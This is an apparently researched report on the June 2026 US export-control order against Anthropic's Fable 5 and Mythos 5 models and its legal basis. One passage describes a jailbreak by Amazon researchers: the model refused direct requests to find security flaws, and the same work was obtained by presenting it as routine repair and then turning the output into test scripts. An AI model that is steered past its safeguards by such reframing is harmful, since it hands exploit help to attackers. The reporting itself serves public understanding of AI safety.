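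A cyber threshold would avoid these problems by relying on tests of what a model can do to real software, but the result depends on how the test is run. A model that AISI stopped at its token limit might have crossed the threshold in a longer test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took the same training compute, yet a tester who left the safeguards on would find very different hacking ability in each. Testing without safeguards is more relevant to a rule about weights, because a thief would not get the classifiers, but the safeguards are part of what a customer gets with hosted access.

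### What was on the list in June 2026

Companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Trump administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation". BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

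When the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, entry 4E091 was still in the regulations, but BIS had publicly disowned it. The entry covered only model weights, and no other entry clearly covered a hosted model. According to Harvard Law Review, the department was unlikely to control the models through the list because of the loss of the Diffusion Rule.

The letter also bypassed the exceptions BIS had built into the list to protect defensive work. Under the 2021 rule, an American company could normally send a controlled penetration-testing tool to a bank in Germany without a licence. From 12 June, Anthropic needed a licence before letting the same bank check its own code with Fable 5.

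## Why did the United States restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

In the June order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence services might get hold of the two models. Officials instead told reporters that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the researchers had found only minor flaws, which weaker models could find too. Neither Amazon nor the government published the evidence, so this account relies heavily on anonymous officials and people close to the company.

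### Tension before the launch

The administration had considered export controls weeks before Fable 5 went on sale. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that traces the dispute to Project Glasswing. Officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to get early access to Mythos. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more organisations had access, but did not name them for several days.

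One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House says it then threatened Anthropic with export controls for the first time. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the Korean firm without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that some news outlets identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. It also cites the Post as reporting that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, was pushing for emergency controls even before the launch.

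If this account is right, Amazon's warning was the last of several complaints. But Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and that the paper's sources were anonymous.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. But an official told Axios that the administration had asked for a delay and that Anthropic had declined, according to Lawfare.

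Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week, found a way past some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because hackers might use such a model against banks. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all companies' frontier models.

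A source in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says instead that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its security advice. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

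On Friday morning Bessent met National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others to discuss the model. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had seen Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

The government called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a company source quoted by Axios. The caller spoke of a "national security threat" but gave no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not open up the whole model. He asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

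A senior White House official described the export controls to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic said that nobody had begged or even asked, and that officials had just set a deadline. The known times lend some support to each side. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have run out at 2:30, and the letter did not arrive until 5:21, so there was time to talk. But Anthropic had only an afternoon to answer a charge that it says officials made only verbally, and it had to work out for itself which report they meant.

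By about 10 p.m. both models were offline worldwide. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out Americans as well. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, kept running.

### What the letter ordered and left out

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Formally, Americans could keep using the models. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

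The stated reason was an "unacceptable risk" that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them from someone else. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he meant. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* says he also did not mention cybersecurity or Jassy's warning.

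He also did not explain why a danger from a few countries called for a ban on all foreigners. The ban might stop a Chinese intelligence officer from using an account opened in Canada, but the officer could still use one opened by an American, which the order did not restrict. Whether the law allowed the order is also disputed.

The Amazon finding does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, because the model's vetted partners already had it without the cyber safeguards and needed no jailbreak. A fear that one of those partners might give others access would be a better explanation, especially after the argument over the Korean company.

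### The government's case

Officials never fully explained their reasoning in public, but their statements can be assembled into a serious argument that starts with the model's abilities. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had described Mythos getting into "almost all" of the agency's classified systems in only hours, according to Defense One (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* says this happened in a controlled test. Warner's account is secondhand, and the public cannot examine the test.

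Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so only the safeguards keep an ordinary customer from using Mythos 5's cyber abilities. Amazon's researchers got past some of those safeguards within two days of the launch. They reported what they found, but a foreign intelligence service would keep a jailbreak secret and continue improving it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who used to run the administration's AI policy, argued that a bypass allowing the "operability of a cyber weapon" could hardly be minor. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) and *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) both describe his account.

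Delay also risked harm that the government could not reverse, since it could not take an exploit back from an attacker. It could restore customers' access to a restricted model, and it did so after a few weeks. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access".

Anthropic had made parts of this argument itself. It had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April because of the danger. Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

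The public evidence is weakest for the reason Lutnick gave in the letter, foreign military intelligence. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who says the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it got access. It may have been the Korean company. Anthropic says officials did not raise Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls, and that it already bars people in China from using its products.

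Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said such work was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He did not say what CAISI had found. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested Fable 5's original safeguards and a later version, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding is in some tension with the order, although even very strong safeguards might not be enough for a model this capable.

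### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had watched a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor, already known flaws, and it said that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. The company had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop the ones that worked. It wrote that applying the government's standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

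On 30 June Anthropic disclosed something that it had not mentioned in the first statement. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The company had by then given the same tasks to other models:

- **Finding the flaws:** Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found.
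- **Demonstrating the exploit:** Those three models could also produce the same demonstration, and so could Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Anthropic says that no model it tried failed.

The fullest outside description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who read it at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked it directly to look for security problems. They then presented the job as ordinary repair work, and the model did it. They turned its output into scripts that test whether a patch works, which took several manual steps.

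Moussouris considers this normal defensive work, which no developer could block without making the model worse at fixing software. She helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on hacking tools and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and the administration dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Andrew Morris, who founded the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs but that the information was "still a long way from dangerous", as GeekWire reports.

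Her description complicates Anthropic's claim that the flaws were already known. Fable 5 might have identified the published flaws from its training data, but Amazon's researchers had just planted others in new code, and the model could have found those only by analysing the code.

Outsiders can use the other models on Anthropic's list, but they can't repeat the comparison without Amazon's code and prompts. A more serious limitation is that the tasks were easy. Opus 4.8 nearly matches Mythos 5 at triggering known flaws and falls far behind only at exploiting them, so a test with simple flaws was unlikely to show a difference between the models. To find out whether the jailbreak unlocks Mythos 5's greater ability to exploit flaws, someone would have to try it on an exploit that weaker models can't write. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris reports such a test.

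Anthropic does give a reason to expect the jailbreak to fail there. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Anthropic believes Amazon's technique unblocked only requests within that margin.

### Three ways to judge the risk

Anthropic and the government measured risk differently, so they could have agreed on every fact in Amazon's paper and still disagreed about the order. Suppose a stranger gives Fable 5 the hospital's letter-scanning program and uses the jailbreak to make it add the missing length check. The repair shows the stranger where the flaw is. The model might also write a short test that crashes any unrepaired copy.

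A government might judge the danger by what the model could do without safeguards. The model might then be able to write the whole script for taking over a hospital's server, so any gap in the safeguards is alarming. One administration official seemed to reason this way, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at that level would have to go through the government first. An advantage of this approach is that nobody needs to predict how far the next jailbreak will go. But it would have counted against Fable 5 from the start, because Anthropic had said at the launch that perfect safeguards were probably impossible, and the government already knew how capable the Mythos models were.

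Amodei argued on the phone that the jailbreak should be judged by what it actually released, a repair and a crash, which leave the stranger far from controlling the server. But a jailbreak report covers only what one team tried. Amazon's researchers had a couple of days, and a patient attacker might get more out of the same technique.

Anthropic's comparison with other models instead measures how much help the jailbreak adds to what attackers already have. If the stranger could have got the same repair and crash from Opus 4.8, Fable 5 leaves the hospital no worse off. Anthropic later made this "capability gain" the first of four criteria in its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks.

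This measure is the most useful one for deciding whether to withdraw a particular product, because withdrawing it achieves little if attackers can switch to another. It is less useful for controlling the overall danger, because each new model becomes part of what is already available, and a series of releases could make attackers much stronger even if each one added only a little. It also provides no argument against restricting Mythos 5, which was much better at writing exploits than the models on Anthropic's list.

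Four members of the House, two from each party, pressed Lutnick on this point on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer, whether unrestricted models also had it, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem before the order.

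### Was the order retaliation?

Some observers saw the order as a continuation of an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government. Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that in February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply". In March, the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, O'Brien and Toropin (2026) call this step unprecedented. The label barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

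The day after the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth linked it to his department's decision to throw Anthropic out three months earlier, writing on X, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order also applied only to Anthropic, although Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about every frontier model. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills.

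Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and a White House official told Axios that it was "completely unrelated". Officials would be expected to deny a connection even if there were one, but the events give the denials some support. Relations had improved after April, when Anthropic began to coordinate with security agencies over Mythos, and the administration had approved the list of 111 organisations. The warning about Fable 5 came from a company that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Hegseth's post shows that he welcomed the order, but not that he had any part in it. He is not among the eight officials Politico names as having joined Friday's meeting or the calls with Amodei.

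The administration's explanation for singling out Anthropic was that no other model matched Mythos. This is partly convincing, because no other public model had matched Mythos's record at writing exploits. But GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, had done about as well as the early Mythos Preview at taking over AISI's simulated company network. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly worked for the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor, though his own criticism of the order does not depend on it.

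There is better evidence that officials were angry about how Anthropic had behaved that month. They complained to reporters about the company's "lack of seriousness", and one said, "They screwed us." A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change of attitude might settle the matter even if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak.

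## Is letting a foreigner use a hosted model an export?

Letting a foreigner use a hosted model is probably not an export under the rules as BIS explained them before June 2026. BIS told cloud companies in 2009 that renting foreigners access to American computers was not an export, and in 2014 that letting them use software on an American server did not export the software. The government has better arguments for other parts of the June order, and no court has ruled on any of them.

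The two legal grounds for the June order, the military-intelligence section of the EAR and the emerging-technology provision of ECRA, let BIS require licences for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Neither covers merely using an item that stays in the United States. Suppose a programmer in Berlin pastes the hospital's letter-scanning program into Fable 5 and asks why long file names crash it. The order could stop her only if the EAR cover the model and Anthropic exports it by answering her.

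Lutnick never said explicitly whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model is an export. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the acts his letter covered: sending or taking the models out of the United States, moving them between foreign countries or within one, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States. That wording would cover an engineer who took a copy of the weights. But Anthropic understood the letter as a ban on all foreign access, and Lutnick's next letter supports that reading. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June he decided that certain partners could safely "access" Mythos 5 and told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the model to them.

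### Is a model technology or software?

The EAR probably cover a model, since they cover almost any goods, software or technology in the United States. But the model's category affects whom the order could apply to.

The government would do better to call the model "technology", the EAR's term for know-how. Rozenshtein considers the weights "the actual technology item itself", and BIS put them in a technology entry in the AI Diffusion Rule. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, long before today's AI models.

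Information counts as technology only if people need it to make or use some item. A chip's design files qualify because a factory needs them to make the chip. Lutnick did not identify any item that people need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to make or use. The government could reply that nobody can run the model's software without the weights. That argument would make the weights technology, but the programmer in Berlin never receives them.

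Software needs no such link to another item. But a finished model most resembles object code, which the deemed-export rule doesn't cover. If a court classified the model as object code, the order would lose most of its effect on foreigners inside the United States.

### Does answering a prompt release the model?

When the programmer sends her question, Anthropic's servers run the model and send back an explanation of the missing length check. The weights stay on the servers. Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

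BIS first considered a similar arrangement in an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to one company's facts. The company rented out computing power, and its customers supplied their own data and programs. BIS (2009) replied that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality, but any non-public manuals or advice it sent them on using the service would count as technology.

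In 2011 BIS decided that a cloud provider would not be making a deemed export if its foreign IT staff saw controlled files that customers had stored, because the provider was not the exporter of those files. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that anyone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, whether or not they have exported anything else. The BIS decision is of little help to Anthropic, because its foreign engineers work with the company's own weights rather than customers' files.

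The closest match to a hosted model is the case in BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), where a company's customers used programs on its server without downloading them. BIS found "no export of software", even if the customers were foreign governments using encryption programs that they would have needed a licence to download. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreigner using Adobe Photoshop on an American server. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the opinion allowed companies that sell online software to grow quickly without treating every customer interaction as a possible export.

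The government can point to differences between these cases and Fable 5. The provider in 2009 could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model and monitors the requests. Photoshop returns the user's own picture with changes, but Fable 5 can tell the programmer something she did not know. BIS allowed for this in 2014, when it added that "there may be export of technology in this context". However, that sentence is more useful for controlling answers than for controlling models, because if Fable 5 explains how to write an exploit, only the explanation reaches Berlin.

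Advisory opinions apply only to the facts they address and do not bind courts. But these three were still on BIS's website in June, and an industry had relied on them. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision, courts should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own regulation if the change unfairly surprises the people who have to follow the regulation.

BIS also narrowed the meaning of "release" in 2016. Harvard Law Review quotes its explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that neither is "theoretical or potential access". For a release to occur, the foreigner has to learn the controlled technology itself. In the same year, BIS decided that sending strongly encrypted technology through foreign servers is generally not an export until somebody gives a foreign person the means to access it, such as a password. The government could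 compare that password to a Fable 5 login, but the login only lets the programmer ask the model questions, not open its weights.

Distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers, is the government's best argument for treating hosted access as an export. If a foreign laboratory can get what the control is supposed to protect by querying the model, where the weights are stored may seem unimportant.

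Harvard Law Review answers with the example of object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Sending object code abroad is still an export of software, so the comparison helps a German programmer in Boston more than one in Berlin, who has to rely on the 2014 opinion.

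The risk of distillation would also justify a much narrower control than the one Lutnick imposed. Distillation takes a huge number of questions, so a programmer asking about one crash doesn't pose that risk. BIS could have required a licence only for customers who send suspicious volumes of questions.

### Can a rule about military intelligence cover the whole world?

According to PocketLaw's *Section 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, the military-intelligence section covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela as well as China and Russia, along with two groups of countries that include Iran and Cuba. A letter requires only an "unacceptable risk" of use or diversion, so the government did not have to prove that any foreign spy had used Fable 5 or that Anthropic knew of one.

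The word "diversion" also supports looking beyond the named countries, because a spy could use a front company elsewhere, and a login is much easier to pass on than physical equipment. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give BIS's finding of risk "a factual basis in public record".

The order's breadth is harder to justify. BIS can use this power to require a licence for "specific exports", a term that fits poorly with an order covering every release to anyone in the world who is not an American or otherwise protected. The section also treats organisations outside the named countries as military-intelligence users only if BIS has identified them. Those limits would mean very little if a general fear of diversion were enough to justify covering the whole world.

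Earlier letters were narrower too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has regularly used such letters to require licences for chip exports to particular customers in China. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the military-intelligence ground against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

BIS could have avoided the export question by using another power. ECRA requires the President to control what Americans do in connection with foreign military-intelligence services, and BIS added such controls to the EAR in 2021. Such controls can cover services. In its 2009 opinion, BIS warned cloud providers that they would need a licence if they knew their service would directly assist certain missile or weapons programmes, even though the service was not an export. On the same reasoning, BIS could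 have forbidden Anthropic to serve Chinese military intelligence while letting the programmer in Berlin keep her account.

### Can BIS control an emerging technology by letter?

ECRA's emerging-technology provision expressly allows interim controls by letter, so the form of the June order is not the problem. The dispute is about what BIS has to do before imposing such controls, because the provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and a period for public comment.

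The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June also raised this in their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published. Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public-notice process before it treated the two models as emerging technology. If it had not, they asked what authority it had to skip the process. They also asked whether any wider control would go through public rulemaking, and gave Lutnick until 26 June to reply.

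According to S&P Global, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that such letters do not always get the interagency review that licence applications do. His statement does not explain how the department identified Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as emerging technologies.

The government could argue that "interim" means until the process is finished. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and an emergency power is of little use if officials must collect public comments first. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, finds the government's case for the order in general persuasive for a similar reason, arguing that officials who fear a dangerous release should stop it first and settle the technical arguments later.

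On the other reading, interim controls fill the gap between identifying a technology and publishing a permanent rule. This fits the text better, because Congress attached the interim power to technologies that had already been through the identification process. Reuters cites an export-control expert who said the department had never used the power before, so no precedent settles the question. Even on the government's reading, access to a hosted model would not be an export.

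### Published models and free speech

The EAR exclude information and software available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic, which had put Fable 5 on general sale.

The defence puts the government in an awkward position. If using Fable 5 reveals the model's technology, Anthropic arguably revealed it to the public on 9 June, when it began selling access. If it does not, there was no release to control. The government can reply that Anthropic's customers did not get access free of restrictions, since the company bars people in China, among other limits. The defence does not cover Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use.

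The First Amendment might protect models even where the EAR's exclusion does not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, compares the June order with the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley*, a case from that period, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also held that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, instead concludes from those years that the government may control intangible code.

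People don't read a model's weights to learn the developer's ideas, so *Junger* is a weak basis for protecting the weights. There is a better free-speech argument for protecting users' conversations with the model. The order stopped foreigners from asking Fable 5 about poetry as well as exploits, and in practice it stopped Americans too. It also set no published standard for restoring access. The House members asked what criteria the department would use to lift the requirement or grant a licence, how long a decision would take and who would make it. Courts are suspicious of any licensing scheme for speech that leaves such questions to officials. But they would first have to accept that the First Amendment protects a model's answers or a user's right to receive them.

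Anthropic could instead argue that the government was punishing it for its views. It has made that argument against the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. A federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" in August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national-security reasons (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. Neither ruling was about export controls, and the evidence of retaliation is weaker for the June order than for the label.

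### If each answer were the export

Rozenshtein suggests that the controlled technology might be the model's answers. Instructions for building a hacking tool, for example, could qualify. This theory avoids the problem of showing that the technology was released, because the answer reaches the user.

Just Security treats the developer as the exporter because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to apply. In 2009 BIS decided that a cloud provider was not the exporter of its customers' results, but those customers had produced the results with their own programs. The exclusion for published information would protect many answers that repeat public material, but not all of them. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and a private reply to one customer does not count as published just because anyone could have asked the same question.

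The theory is more convincing than the claim that access is an export, but it does not fit Lutnick's order. He named the models rather than any category of answer, and he did not identify the controlled items that dangerous answers would relate to. Most of what Fable 5 writes is unrelated to any such item. Rozenshtein explains that to defend a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep the controlled answers from foreigners. The case would then depend on the disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak. The government would also have to explain why answers the model has not yet written are more than "potential access".

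Under a control on answers, Anthropic could normally answer the Berlin programmer's question about the crash without a licence, especially if she works for the company that maintains the program. If she then asks how to get past the computer's defences and run her own commands, the reply might count as know-how for developing intrusion software. It would be exempt if she needed it to report the flaw or respond to an attack. Anthropic could therefore need a licence to send a reply to one German user but not to send the same reply to another, and it would have to tell the two cases apart from what the users typed.

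A company could manage this by checking every customer's identity and purpose, or by refusing to discuss certain subjects with anyone. Just Security calls broad refusals unworkable because export rules cover so much of engineering and Chinese developers do not face comparable restrictions. It recommends that the agencies focus on the most sensitive subjects and consider what foreign models can already do.

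The June order bound only Anthropic, but the definition of technology applies to everyone. If a model's answers can be controlled exports, other American developers may already have broken the rules without receiving any letter.

### The Legion lawsuit

*Legion LegalTech v. United States* could have tested these arguments. Legion, which makes litigation technology, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and says it had a contractual right to use the model. Some of its employees are in Canada. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

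Its main claim is that the order went beyond what ECRA allows. It also argues that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. That protection comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Lutnick did not rely on.

ECRA itself is a larger obstacle for Legion. People who think a federal agency has broken the law usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside unlawful or poorly reasoned decisions. ECRA exempts export-control decisions from that kind of review, and from the usual duty to consult the public before making rules. Legion can still raise constitutional claims or argue that BIS acted wholly outside its powers, though in 2025 the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass".

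One earlier case shows how hard such claims are to win. BIS had put a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist over forced labour, and the company argued that ECRA did not allow blacklisting for human-rights reasons. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the appeals court in Washington refused to block the listing because the company had not shown an obvious enough violation of the statute. An appeal by Legion would go to the same court.

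The case may also be moot, because Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. There has been no reported ruling. Courts sometimes continue with a case when the government has stopped doing something but could easily start again, and Legion has some evidence that the government could do so here. Lutnick's announcement, quoted by Fox Business, referred to the risks "now presented" by the models and did not concede that the order had been unlawful. Kessler said in July that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose developers did not cooperate. But Legion would probably have to show that it was itself likely to lose access again.

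### What Congress and BIS have done about remote access

Five months before the June order, the House passed a bill to settle the question. The *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service", if the Commerce Secretary decided that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This would cover the programmer in Berlin, as well as a German in Boston who used a server in another city. BIS would still have to write rules stating which items and users needed a licence.

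The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The current bill went to the Senate banking committee, where PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still lists it.

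Opponents of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have this power. The bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked it. Latham & Watkins quotes Senator Dave McCormick as saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on American chips over the internet. But courts give little weight to bills that have not become law, since Congress may only want to remove doubt about existing law. McCormick was also talking about chips, and a customer who rents a chip learns nothing about how to make one, whereas a model's answer may itself contain controlled information.

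In November 2026, BIS issued a chip rule that regulates remote computing without relying on the bill. A company now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading model from 2023.

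Shipping a chip abroad is an export on any reading of the law, so BIS attached a condition to the chip and did not have to argue that logging in to it is also an export. The condition still applies after delivery, so an operator who later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence. Morrison Foerster finds some of BIS's claims about earlier data-centre projects contestable. The method also requires a physical export, and there is none when a foreigner uses a model that runs on chips in Virginia.

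### Which parts of the order would hold up?

The government has strong grounds for treating the weights as a controlled item and for using a letter. It can also reasonably argue that models this good at writing exploits might reach foreign military intelligence. An order that required licences only for copies of the weights, or for customers with suspected links to Chinese or Russian intelligence, would have been much easier to defend.

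The weakest step is the claim that Anthropic exports a model whenever a foreigner uses it. Two other claims are nearly as doubtful: that the military-intelligence ground applies worldwide, and that the government can use the emerging-technology power without the process Congress prescribed. No court has decided whether a hosted model's answers are controlled technology, whether selling access to a model counts as publishing it, or whether the First Amendment protects the model's users.

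Limits on judicial review make these objections less useful in practice. A judge could think that BIS had misread its own rules and still leave a similar order in force because the mistake was not obvious enough. A developer that disobeyed the order while waiting for a ruling would risk criminal penalties.

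## What must a developer do to keep foreign nationals out?

To obey the June order and keep its American customers, Anthropic would have had to identify which users were foreign persons. Its records did not show this, so it shut out everyone. A ban on foreign staff is easier to apply because employers already know who needs a visa. Chip makers and defence contractors have worked under similar rules for decades.

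### Why customer records don't show nationality

A developer usually knows where a customer connects from, how she pays and perhaps which company she works for. An internet address gives only a rough location, which she can disguise. Even an exact location would be a poor guide to nationality, because a German may be studying in Boston and an American may be on holiday in Berlin. Payment details are no more reliable, since American banks issue cards to foreigners who live in the United States.

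A developer can't tell from a company's place of registration whether the people using its account are foreign persons. A software company registered in Ohio is American, but some of its programmers may be on work visas, which makes them foreign persons. A company registered in Germany is itself a foreign person, so an American on its staff could lose access too.

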